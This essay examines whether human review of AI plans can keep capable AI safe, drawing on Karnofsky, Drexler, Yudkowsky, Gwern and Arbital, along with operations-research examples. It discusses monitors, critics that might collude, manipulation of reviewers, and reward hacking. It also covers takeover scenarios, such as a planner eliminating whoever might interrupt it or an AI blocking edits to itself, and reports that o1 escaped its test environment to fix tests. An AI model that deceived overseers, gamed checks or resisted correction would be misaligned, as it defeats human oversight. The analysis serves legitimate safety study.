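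Tallinn objected that the safeguard would be easy to remove, because anyone could write a short master program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and carries it out. In his example, the master program queries the tool for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected rival groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed that a master program would probably be easy to add, and that the tool would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one who let other people act as a check. Review by the user cannot remove the danger from a greedy or malicious user, who would be the one doing the review.

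Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, disputed the proposal in a long reply. Karnofsky lost some confidence in it between 2012 and 2015, for reasons he gave in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had expected AI researchers to reject the institute's warnings by arguing that AI would consist of tools, but he saw none make that argument. He had also learned more about machine learning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, seemed to make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks of numbers, made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. Karnofsky still saw potential in tools, but also a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

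In the 2011 loop, prediction, scoring and reporting are separate lines of code, so a programmer can change the reporting line without changing the others. A trained model may go from a request to an action without any such division.

### Known boundaries around opaque parts

Drexler accepts that trained models are opaque and thinks it unwise to assume that future ones will be easier to understand. He argues that people can manage without understanding a model's internals if they know what information goes in, what task the model does and what comes out.

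A system cannot use or pass on information that it never received, in training or afterwards. It can draw inferences, so the limits of its knowledge are fuzzy, but Drexler argues that they still exist. Nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Skills have limits too, and a vision system will not turn out to be good at proving theorems. These limits hold however the parts of a system encode their messages to one another, so developers can rely on them without decoding the messages.

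Developers can also monitor which resources a system uses. If it has to call separate services for parts of its work, the pattern of calls shows roughly what the work is about. A system that organizes food production would reasonably call services for preparing and delivering food. If it called a service for synthesizing neurotoxins that could go into food, a monitor could flag the call without understanding any of the system's reasoning.

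Drexler claims that stronger optimization can make a system safer, provided that the task is limited in time, space and scope, and that the objective penalizes resource use and side effects that people care about. Optimization then tends to remove abilities the task does not require, because they waste resources, much as the design of a racing car leaves no room for passengers. He writes that optimized components will have no spare time to think about world domination.

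These boundaries restrict what a system can do, but it can still return a bad answer within them. Dantzig's program had data only on foods and nutrients, which limited it to planning diets, but it still recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. A penalty for side effects helps only if the objective somehow covers the right ones, so the problem of the missing constraint returns.

Limiting what a useful system knows is also hard. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that a translation system should ideally know everything about the world and human beings, because it would then translate better. Such a system would have few gaps in its knowledge to keep it safe, so its safety would have to come from the narrowness of its task.

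### Help for the reviewer

Drexler proposes dealing with missing constraints by training models to predict what people would approve of. Developers could train them on news, fiction, advice columns, court records and moral philosophy, and could invite the public to find difficult cases that the models get wrong. Such a model is meant to replace some of the good sense that Dantzig's doctor expected of people, and might have removed the 200 bouillon cubes from the menu before anyone saw it.

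The same models could be used to decide when to consult a person. The system would send a choice for human review if a model predicts that people would care about it but the prediction of whether they would approve is uncertain. At Zalando, such a filter could have picked out the few overrides that needed thought from the huge batches that pricing managers had to approve.

A model of approval can evaluate only the consequences that a person or another system has predicted. Drexler acknowledges that it may miss unpredictable, unintended consequences. He expects the criteria for approval to be fairly simple for self-driving cars but perhaps intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

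Drexler would therefore also use AI systems as critics. Engineers who develop complex systems already compare rival proposals, submit them to independent review and have one team attack what another has built. These practices require contributors who are independent of one another. Drexler argues that AI developers can easily produce such competitors, critics and testers, and that the critics can become more capable along with the systems they examine. A reviewer would then read each proposal alongside the best objections to it.

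The arrangement would fail if the critics cooperated with the systems they were supposed to criticize. Drexler's recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes to prevent this by giving the systems opposed roles, training them differently and restricting their communication. He argues that people could then trust the result without a guarantee that every component is reliable.

Critics can also fail together without cooperating, because they lack the same information. A hundred AI critics working from the records of Peru's environmental agency would have had no more information about its analysts than the optimizer had. Only the managers could have supplied the missing information. Limited information makes a critic less useful, even though it makes an opaque system easier to contain.

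Drexler's report describes what AI critics could do, and only experiments can show how often they find faults that people miss.

### Proposals for people to judge

Review is already part of some kinds of work, such as engineering, where an engineer proposes a design and somebody else decides whether to build it. Drexler's main example of a planning task that very capable AI could do safely is engineering design, which he divides into steps. One component communicates with the client in ordinary language, using sketches and earlier designs. Another turns the conversation into formal objectives and constraints. The core of the system then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. Designs that survive screening and comparison with other candidates may be used, and experience with them informs later designs.

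The early steps resemble Brown and Rosenthal's advice to describe a model in the client's language before running it. An AI system could ask many more questions than an analyst has time for and remind the client of considerations people usually care about. Drexler also proposes that it report possible failures and perverse consequences to users and regulators, and keep monitoring the product once it is in use.

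Drexler concludes that oversight is "not an impediment, but a source of value". The purpose of design is to give people what they want, so a company that stops consulting its clients to save time will probably end up with a worse product. This is a good answer to the worry that competition will remove people from the process, at least where the client bears the consequences, but it is weaker where other people do. The leaders at Stanford were the clients for the vaccine formula, and they could approve it without consulting any residents. In biomedical research, another of Drexler's examples, laws and institutional rules require oversight on behalf of people who are not clients.

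In a later essay, Drexler extends this pattern to large projects in general and calls it the open agency model, where "agency" means something like an organization. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, a single system that forms and carries out its own plans, possibly without showing them to anyone. In an open agency, people give a goal to several generative models, which produce text, images or plans on request. Each model proposes plans, and people choose among them with the help of separate critics, discarding most of the proposals. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler's everyday example is travel planning, in which the AI suggests options and then makes the reservations, a bounded task.

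In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares this to how institutions run ambitious projects. No single person understands every part of a spacecraft, but spacecraft still reach the Moon. He sees the spread of AI products that combine several components as a sign that development is moving this way.

An open agency has an important advantage over a unitary agent for human review. One system makes the plan and others carry it out, so the plan has to be in a form that the others can interpret. This gives reviewers a document to examine, as there was in Dantzig's kitchen. People may be able to read the plan too, and Drexler considers a poorly explained one a good candidate for rejection.

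But readers can follow a plan and still miss its faults. Tiny errors in the data could ruin the optimal plan for PILOT4, for example, and readers would have missed that. Drexler also allows that large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. If copies of one model wrote and criticized the plans, they would probably share blind spots, and the critics would catch fewer faults than the same number of independent critics.

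### Decisions that can wait

Some decisions leave little time for review. Drexler accepts that a person who has to approve each move will lose to a faster machine in missile guidance or high-frequency trading. He calls such decisions tactical and expects competition to put AI in direct control of many of them. The open agency model makes a similar exception for driving and board games, where a single agent that both plans and acts may be efficient and unproblematic.

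Drexler describes strategic decisions as having higher stakes, less urgency and criteria that may be ambiguous. He sees little reason to give up control of them, since "if AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." People can also plan fast action in advance. The United States, for example, has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy allows for an almost immediate counterstrike. Drexler thinks events will rarely require a completely new strategy at superhuman speed.

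In the 2018 talk, Drexler chose a difficult case, the use of AI in war. A commander might want to trade off the effect on opposing forces against civilian deaths and the reaction of other countries. Drexler argued that commanders would ask for a set of good plans that make this trade-off in different ways and pick one themselves, rather than have a system guess how they weigh these things. He also expected them to keep this power because people in high positions do not like giving up power.

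How much protection this offers depends on what the commander does with the options. Drexler suggests that if time is short, a leader could glance through the options, trusting that all of them are very good, and make "a quick, gut choice". This keeps the leader in charge, but it is not much of a review. If Dantzig had taken ten seconds to choose between three menus, he could have picked the one he preferred, but he might not have noticed that all three contained too much salt.

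Tactical decisions can also do serious harm. Each price that a pricing algorithm sets is a small, fast decision, but the £0.01 prices cost many small sellers a great deal of money. Nobody will read such a system's individual answers in time, so people have to review it earlier, by inspecting its objective and constraints and by running trials.

Drexler makes a related distinction about AI development. People can participate in research, which may slow it down. They can also guide it by setting goals and judging results, or monitor it by watching for signs of danger and stepping in. He argues that guidance and monitoring need not delay the cycle in which AI systems improve algorithms and training methods, because they happen outside it. He limits this argument to basic research, whose products need not affect the world directly. Applications do affect it, and he expects many of them to need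 repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. His case therefore depends heavily on how quickly organizations put AI systems into use.

### Advice that gains nothing by persuasion

The argument so far depends on the reviewer reading an honest proposal, but a very capable system might learn to write proposals that people accept. Drexler's solution is to change what developers reward.

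Suppose a system can give a client one of two pieces of advice, and that advice the client ignores is worth nothing.

| | Value if followed | How often clients follow it | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice A | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Advice B | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

If developers optimize the system for results, it will choose B, because 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. Clients do better on average with B, but the same objective also rewards persuasion. If the system can exaggerate the benefits of A so that 90 percent of clients follow it, A's average result rises from 5 to 9, so the system scores higher by misleading people than by recommending B. Drexler expects a sufficiently capable system to give distorted accounts of costs, benefits and risks at the very least.

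Now suppose developers optimize the advice for its value if followed. The system chooses A, which scores 10 whether half the clients follow it or nearly all do, so exaggeration adds nothing to the score. If v is the value of the advice when followed and p is the probability that the client follows it, the first objective is pv, which rises with p, and the second is v, which does not depend on p.

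One drawback of this neutrality is that clients who get A without any persuasion end up with 5 on average, when B would have given them 7.2. The objective also gives no credit for a clear and honest explanation, so developers would have to reward that separately. It doesn't penalize persuasion either, so it would not discourage a salesman's manner that a system had picked up from its training data.

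Developers also need to measure v carefully. Suppose a diet is worth 10 to determined people and 2 to everyone else, and the two groups are the same size. If everyone follows it, its average value is 6. If the system describes the diet so grimly that only determined people try it, the average among those who follow it is 10. A developer who looked only at clients who took the advice would therefore reward the system for influencing who takes it. To avoid this, the developer has to estimate what the advice would do for every client who receives it, including those who turn it down.

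Drexler proposes that a system usually offer several options, each with its projected costs, benefits and risks, because people's preferences may not reduce to one score. The system can drop an option when another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The client chooses among the rest. A system optimized in this way gains nothing by steering that choice.

### What people may approve

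A system that is not rewarded for persuading people can still propose bad options. Drexler notes that avoiding options that meet an objective in a perverse way depends on the quality of the options and their assessment. Dantzig's program, for example, printed its menu without comment, but the menu met its objective perversely by including vinegar.

Competition is a harder problem because it can undo a careful choice of objective. Suppose a rival company offers advice C, which is worth only 3 if followed but which clients follow 95 percent of the time. Its average result is 2.85. C is worse than A and B on both measures, and beats them only in how often clients follow it. If companies succeed by selling advice that people like, C may take over the market even though other developers followed Drexler's rule. Drexler expects that competition will often favour manipulative systems unless something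 counteracts it, and writes that this already happens. He thinks effective countermeasures will probably also need AI that can influence large audiences.

Drexler accepts that other dangers remain. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects that people will be able to use advanced services to build dangerous agents. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he lists human misuse, deceptive systems and reward hacking (scoring well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose) among the remaining risks. He treats them as engineering and governance problems, not as inevitable results of high capability.

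Drexler's most important concession is that even effective human oversight "is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because a system can give people what they think they want and still harm them. He compares this to news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy. Anne could reject the computer's menus because they were revolting. If Dantzig had told the program to maximize how much they would enjoy reading the menu, it might have produced one that they both approved immediately and that was just as bad for him.

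## The view that human review does not carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to Karnofsky's tool was that the step of displaying the plan hides much of the difficulty. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) allows that a system that only makes plans may be the best design, and it does not argue that an agent would be safer. But Yudkowsky denied that a planner far more capable than people becomes safe just because someone reads its plans first. He called the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English", because nobody had turned it into mathematics.

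His argument has five premises:

1. Reporting a plan is a hard problem in itself, because the true reason for the plan may be too long to read and its consequences too many to list.
2. People cannot verify some answers for themselves.
3. If developers require plans to be understandable, the reader's beliefs become part of what the system optimizes.
4. Most software does not wait for approval, because approval costs more than it is worth.
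5. Nobody has said precisely what a human approval step gains.

If these arguments are correct, requiring human approval is not enough to show that a powerful planner is safe. Yudkowsky concluded that specialists would have to judge a tool's design as carefully as an agent's.

### What a report leaves out

Karnofsky's sketch of a tool ended with the single instruction "report". Yudkowsky used Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to show how much that instruction involves. Suppose Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the player wants to know why. The true reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the program has scored. No player could read all of that, so someone has to design a shorter explanation.

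Part of the reason may also be an accident of how the search was done. Karnofsky's loop tried every action on a list, but a real planner saves time by not checking every option. A route planner can accept any route that is, for example, no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Which of those routes it returns depends on details of the algorithm that have nothing to do with the driver.

A plan's consequences are as hard to report as the reasons for it. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. The system will report the loss only if it treats music as something people care about. If it instead lists every changed file, the list will be too long to read. A missing constraint can therefore lead the optimizer to choose a harmful plan and also keep the harm out of the report. Anne Dantzig did not have this problem, because the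 menu listed everything she would have to cook.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* gives a more extreme case. A system asked to prevent human suffering might find two plans, one that kills everyone and one that cures all diseases and makes everyone young and immortal. Both would end human disease, so a summary that mentioned only that would be true of either. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen takes Armstrong's point to be that a summary may omit the drawback people would care about most, or make the plan sound as attractive as possible.

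Karnofsky replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that ordinary software had already dealt with this problem many times. He could not have understood a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map showed him what he needed to know. This is a good reply for route planners, because a driver has to judge whether a route is acceptable but doesn't need to know why it beat the others, and the map shows most of what matters to the driver.

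Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain, and that the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, would be much harder to explain. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

Even a route map doesn't show a reviewer how the route will affect traffic. Gwern points out that drivers who follow their directions change the traffic, and that routes chosen separately for each driver can make everyone slower. People in Los Angeles and elsewhere have often accused navigation apps of this. Each driver can review a route and correctly find it sensible, because the harm appears only when thousands of others also follow their directions.

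### Answers people cannot verify

Some answers would be hard to judge even with a complete report. In Yudkowsky's example, a planner proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. A protein's effects depend on the shape it folds into, and a person cannot work out that shape by reading the sequence, so the reader would have to trust the prediction without being able to check it.

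But it can be much easier to verify an answer than to find it. Rubik's Cube, which Yudkowsky discussed for another purpose, is an example. Computer scientists took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Anyone can check the algorithm's solution to a given position in a minute or two by turning the cube. Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. According to Gwern, he notes that people can check some kinds of answer with little effort, and can put more effort into verifying a random sample of others. A laboratory could also test the protein by making it and measuring its shape before any patient took it.

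These checks work best on narrow claims. It is easy to check that twenty turns solve a Rubik's cube, but much harder to show that no shorter solution exists. A laboratory can establish a protein's shape far more easily than it can establish that the protein will not harm patients ten years later. Dantzig could have verified by arithmetic that the menu with 200 bouillon cubes met every stated requirement, even though it would have been a very bad meal. Easy verification catches wrong answers to the stated problem, but it does not catch a missing constraint unless somebody thinks to test for it.

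### Plans written to be understood

Users who have taken a dozen answers on faith might want the developers to reward understandable plans. In Karnofsky's loop, the score depended only on the predicted outcome of an action a. If the developers reward understanding, the system must also choose an explanation e and predict what the reader will believe after reading it. It can then raise its score by improving the plan or by changing what the reader believes.

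Yudkowsky simplified an example from one of Karnofsky's readers. A patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that there is no cure and that death is near, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. The prediction proves accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment costs nothing. A system could give this answer if developers rewarded it for telling people accurate things. If they rewarded good outcomes instead, it might tell useful lies, and if they rewarded happiness, it might persuade people to take drugs. Yudkowsky expected every simple version of the requirement to have some such fault, though he did not predict any particular one.

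One remedy is to choose the plan and the wording separately. A contributor to the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* thought tools would tend to do this anyway. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014), written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that developers could have a system search for a plan that would produce many paperclips if someone carried it out, rather than for a sentence that would get the listener to produce many. A good plan that sounds terrible would then outscore a persuasive plan that works less well. Drexler's rule of scoring advice by its value if followed has the same effect. Grace accepts that people might still overlook something perverse in the plan, "but at least the plan won't be designed to hide it."

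This is a strong reply to the worry about manipulation, because a system that ignores what the reader will believe has no reason to mislead. But it makes the reporting problem worse, because such a system also has no reason to be clear. Karnofsky proposed printing the plan with a fixed procedure that has no objective of its own. Yudkowsky thought such a procedure was conceivable for a planner more capable than people, but hard to build, because the planner might represent the world in terms no person uses. It might have no concept that corresponds to a house or a patient. Route planners avoid this difficulty because people already agree on how to draw a road.

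### The price of approval

Karnofsky thought it natural for AI to develop as a tool, because most software he knew of already worked that way. Yudkowsky suspected that it seemed so because people notice the programs that interact with them. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move their arms and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without anyone's approval. People could have approved these actions, but consulting them would have been too burdensome or added too little.

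How much review slows a system depends on how often the system has to stop. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), another of her reading-group notes, Grace observed that a daily check would slow the system little if it did an enormous amount of work in between. If a person had to understand every decision about how the system used its internal resources, the work could become very slow. She added that even a disadvantage that is small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe might leave a supervised system unable to compete.

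Gwern bases much of his case on that competition. He uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. If review takes up a fraction r of the total time and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

Suppose a program takes eight hours to produce a plan and a person takes two to review it. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, the total falls from ten hours to just over two, and review accounts for 96 percent of it. Speeding up the program further would save less than five minutes, while removing the reviewer would make the process 26 times faster. An organization therefore has more to gain from removing the reviewer as its AI improves.

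Gwern also argues that the person eventually stops helping. In advanced chess, people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing and people picked among their suggestions. By around 2007, players increasingly won because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

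Chess probably makes reviewers look less useful than they are elsewhere. The rules define a win completely, so a human partner knows of no constraint that the program lacks. The managers in Peru could help because the optimizer's objective left out much of what they knew.

Gwern also argues that an agent, given enough data to learn when acting helps, should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always restrict itself to giving advice. Acting also helps a system learn. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, reached a professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became better than any human by playing against itself. YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning, and its lead researcher called this the largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system accounted for the later effects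 of its recommendations, and could "lead the users toward a different state".

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. A planner looks for the best use of its owner's resources, which include the planner itself, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent.

Gwern was right about the commercial point. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger from advanced AI, explains that AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because users want them to. It also describes how o1, an OpenAI model, got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

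But Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. He counts a system as more of an agent if it chooses which photographs to learn from or how long to work on a question. Neither choice prevents a person from reading the final answer. AlphaGo learned by playing, but its operators could still look at each move before placing the stone. The argument about learning is therefore a reason to let systems act during training, but much less of a reason to remove review afterwards. The argument about time is more serious, although it matters little when the rest of the work is slow. Two hours of review will hardly put a company at a disadvantage if its factory takes three years to build.

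### What approval gains

Yudkowsky tried to describe precisely what happens when a person approves an AI's suggestion, and admitted that he had not made much progress. As a rough model, let p be the probability that a plan is bad, L the harm it would do, and c the probability that the reviewer catches it. The expected harm is pL without review and p(1 − c)L with it. An organization has to weigh this reduction in harm against the reviewer's time and the good plans that the reviewer rejects.

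Bounded services reduce L. A translation system that makes a bad mistake in a restaurant menu does little damage, so people can use it safely without knowing c very well. This is the best reply to Yudkowsky's complaint, but it works only if the harm is limited. A mistranslated medicine label can kill someone, even though translating it is the same bounded task.

The formula also treats c as fixed, but a search can reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches 99 percent of bad plans, and that a system keeps submitting new bad plans until one is approved. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the probability that one is approved within the first hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This can happen even if the system does not intend to deceive the reviewer.

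An AI that can act might describe its plan to people before carrying it out. This could be done by what Bostrom calls a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, or by a sovereign, which pursues long-range objectives on its own. Grace doubted that such a preview would help much if the system was wrong about what people value. A short preview has to leave out nearly everything about a large and complicated future, and if the system does not predict that people would object to some feature of the plan, it has no reason to point that feature out. The preview helps when the system has identified such a feature but is uncertain how people would feel about it. Drexler's proposal to refer uncertain choices to a person would also catch only these cases.

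Approval may also come too late. In passages that Gwern quotes, Bostrom argues that a tool versatile enough to replace an agent would need very powerful internal search, and might plan how to conduct it. The plan could begin with getting more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. If the software carried out these steps, disaster would come before there was an answer to review. Bostrom thought it might be better to build such a system as an agent from the start, so that programmers could more easily see the criteria behind its output.

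This danger requires software that can affect the world while it is still searching. Dantzig's program could not, and developers can try to keep later systems from doing so. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 16*, one reader suggested giving a system a fixed amount of energy for each question, enforced by a meter and a circuit breaker. Another doubted that a system would need much energy to threaten humanity. Such limits protect people by reducing what the system can do, whether or not anyone understands its answer.

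### Forbidding one answer at a time

Dantzig dealt with each bad menu by forbidding what was wrong with it and running the program again. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that this procedure will fail with a powerful AI. If developers add a penalty that rules out the system's top choice, the system may next choose the most similar option that avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that this option may be just as dangerous.

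In Arbital's example, developers give an AI the objective of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin would meet the objective better. The developers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points for administering heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They forbid every listed drug, and it starts to plan research into a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs at all, and it considers building a separate machine to administer them, then paying people to do it, then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After each correction, the AI goes back to harmless work and the problem seems solved, until it becomes capable enough to think of something else.

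For a long time in this story, the developers review each plan before anyone acts on it, and their corrections work. They can infer little about the next plan from this success, because the objective still favours any way of producing happiness that they have not forbidden. Eventually the AI can prevent them from editing it, and it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

The diet followed the same pattern on a small scale. When Dantzig limited the bran, the next menu contained molasses instead. The comparison fails in other respects. Dantzig's list of some 500 foods was fixed, so he could eventually have set a sensible limit on every one, and the program could not have invented a new food to get around them. Arbital's AI finds new options between rounds, so its developers have no complete list to work through. The molasses was also as easy to spot as the bran, while a more capable AI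 might move on to options whose faults are harder to see, and it might resist correction, which Dantzig's program could not do.

According to Arbital, the problem should arise under three conditions. The system must be searching for whatever satisfies some criterion. The range of options must be too complicated for people to be sure they have described everything close to a forbidden one. And the system must lack an exact definition of what people want. In tic-tac-toe, anyone can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent. In chess there are far too many possibilities to check, but the program has an exact definition of winning, so programmers do not have to keep forbidding bad moves.

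Most bounded services fall between these games and the real world. A route planner chooses only among roads, but a system that designs medicines chooses among a vast number of molecules. "Poisonous" is a simple word to a person, but no simple list of forbidden structures covers everything it means. Arbital recommends that developers specify which kinds of option are allowed, instead of allowing everything except what they have thought to forbid. For example, Dantzig could have restricted his program to meals that Anne already cooked. Brown and Rosenthal's limits on departures from the previous plan work similarly, and both approaches rule out good new plans along with bad ones.

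Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that the argument applies only to a design that reasonable people would not use. He agreed that maximizing an explicit objective and adding penalties for bad solutions "looks totally doomed", so he expected developers to build systems that do not maximize anything so explicit. The response was that systems trained to do what people approve of would probably also end up maximizing something over a wide range of options, once someone worked out their design in detail, but neither side offered an experiment.

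### When tasks outgrow their supervisors

Drexler's open agency avoids some of these problems by having people choose among competing plans at every stage. Critics of the model doubt that this gives people much control over complicated work. Choosing one of N proposals conveys log₂ N bits of information about what the chooser wants, so picking the best of eight plans conveys three bits. Even picking the best of four billion would convey only about 32 bits, enough to store four letters of ordinary text. A plan for an advanced task contains thousands of times more information than that, and the system has to supply the rest.

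People can convey more than this by commenting on an answer, as Anne did when she objected to the vinegar. Written comments on one draft can easily contain more information than a choice among a million drafts. But the reviewer has to understand the draft well enough to say what is wrong with it.

The critics expect that condition to fail as AI takes on harder problems. Once the work exceeds what people can supervise, an open agency becomes in effect a single AI system with many parts, and the people in it approve plans they cannot judge. Dividing the system into parts offers limited reassurance, because the whole can go wrong even when each part does its job properly, as sometimes happens in companies full of decent people. A written plan may also not show how the model reached its conclusions.

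Supporters of bounded services can reply that people should divide the work until they can judge each piece. They would give an AI a series of narrower tasks instead of telling it to cure cancer, and check each result. This would take longer, though most people would probably accept some delay for safety. It also works only if the faults show up in the pieces and people check every piece, whereas at Zalando the new prices in individual countries went unchecked.

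The two views differ on opacity, breadth of search and speed. Drexler thinks that people can review an opaque model's answers without following its reasoning, while Yudkowsky expects that a very capable system's answers will also be too hard to check. A wider search may give people more good plans and more criticism of them, or it may find more plans whose faults they miss. If AI systems work much faster than their reviewers, organizations may keep review only for the most important decisions, or may drop it even there because their rivals have.

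## Whether people can check answers from a model they cannot read

A reviewer can check an answer in several ways, and only one of them requires a readable model. Anne Dantzig rejected the vinegar by reading the menu. She never saw the linear program that produced the menu, and seeing it would not have helped her much. Critics of human review nonetheless see a serious obstacle in the opacity of trained models, whose workings people usually cannot follow by reading them.

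A reviewer who cannot read the model can still read its answer, as Anne did, or test the answer by calculation or by trying it out. How much it matters that the model is unreadable depends on how useful reading it was and whether a test can replace that reading.

### Opacity before AI

Operations researchers were losing their understanding of their own models long before they had large neural networks. In *Restoring Transparency to Computational Solutions*, Geoffrion (2002) attributed this to computing power growing exponentially while analytical thinking advanced slowly, which led analysts to compute more and think less. Geoffrion wrote that their tools "typically tell you what but not why." One example was a neural network that flags credit card purchases as possible fraud. If investigators know why a purchase was flagged, their job is easier and the cardholder is more likely to forgive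 the questions.

People can understand some parts of a computation and not others. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2019) distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, the code that implements it, and how that code actually runs. Engineers usually understand the algorithm that trained a model and the code that runs it, but they may still have no idea why the model gave a particular answer.

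Geoffrion's remedy was the one he had proposed in 1976, a simple model that explains the large one. This time he used it to explain a whole curve. A mining company had 23 products, 12 plants, 51 possible warehouse sites and 110 customer zones. Analysts ran an optimizer seven times, each time fixing a different number of warehouses. Let n* be the cheapest number and C(n) the cost with n warehouses, leaving out costs that hardly depend on n. The simple model predicts

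C(n) / C(n*) = ⅓(n / n*) + ⅔√(n* / n)

The first term is the fixed cost of the warehouses and the second is the cost of delivery. Freight rates, demand and building costs cancel out. With 40 percent too many warehouses, the company would pay only 3 percent more than the minimum, and with half the best number it would pay 11 percent more. The seven results from the full model lay close to this curve. A manager who understands the curve can use it to check later reports. For example, a claim that two extra warehouses would raise these costs by a fifth is probably wrong.

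Geoffrion's other example came from New York, where consultants in the 1970s simulated police patrol cars with a 700-line program. No official would read through hours of simulated emergency calls, but the average wait follows a short formula. If λ calls arrive each minute, each of N cars can finish μ calls a minute, and P is the chance that a caller finds every car busy, then

average wait = P / (Nμ − λ)

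The denominator is the precinct's spare capacity. In one of Geoffrion's illustrations, a call arrives about every six minutes and keeps a car busy for about 28 minutes. Five cars can just keep up. The chance that all five are busy is 78 percent, which makes the average wait about 47 minutes. A sixth car more than triples the spare capacity, and standard queueing theory then gives an average wait of about 8 minutes. An official who understood this would distrust any simulation that reported short waits with five cars. The simple model gave shorter delays than the detailed simulation. The consultants had expected this, because the simulation could send several cars to a call and the simple model sends only one.

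Explanations like these cover only the broad features of an answer. They can show why a company needs 20 warehouses, but not why it needs one in a particular town. Geoffrion also saw little use for them once an automated system is running and hardly anyone reviews individual cases. Many AI services are automated in this way.

### Seeing the workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model, a simple formula that adds up a dollar amount for each feature. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two features or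 all eight. The groups saw the same apartments and, in nearly every case, the same predicted prices, so the difference between them was how the model was presented.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers tested whether participants would catch this weakness by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. A careful participant should have estimated a price well below the prediction.

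| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about the odd layout | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

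People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. In the test case where the formula was wrong, seeing it made people worse at correcting the mistake in three of the four experiments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning in the fourth experiment fits this explanation, since it improved the estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. So does the third experiment, in which participants looked at each apartment before they could see a formula. A developer could train a second model to flag unusual cases, or ask reviewers for their own estimate first, even if nobody can read the main model.

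The participants were members of the public who were paid between $1 and $2.50, and a professional valuer with money at stake might have noticed the bathrooms. But the model was a linear formula with two coefficients, which is about as readable as a model can be. If reading it did not help, a readable summary of a much larger model might not help either.

The researchers themselves benefited from reading the formula, because they could see from the large figure for bathrooms which apartments it would get wrong. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Developers of an opaque model can't choose test cases this way, which seems a greater loss than anything the participants missed by not seeing the workings.

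### Answers that come with a certificate

Along with an answer, some optimizers return a certificate, which is extra output that lets someone verify the answer without repeating the search that found it. Linear programs have particularly good certificates.

Suppose a small plant makes x tonnes of one product and y tonnes of another each week, earning €3,000 a tonne on the first and €2,000 on the second. In thousands of euros, it wants to maximize

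3x + 2y

subject to

- x + y ≤ 4 (days of labour)
- x + 3y ≤ 6 (places in the drying room)
- x ≤ 3 (raw material for the first product)
- x, y ≥ 0

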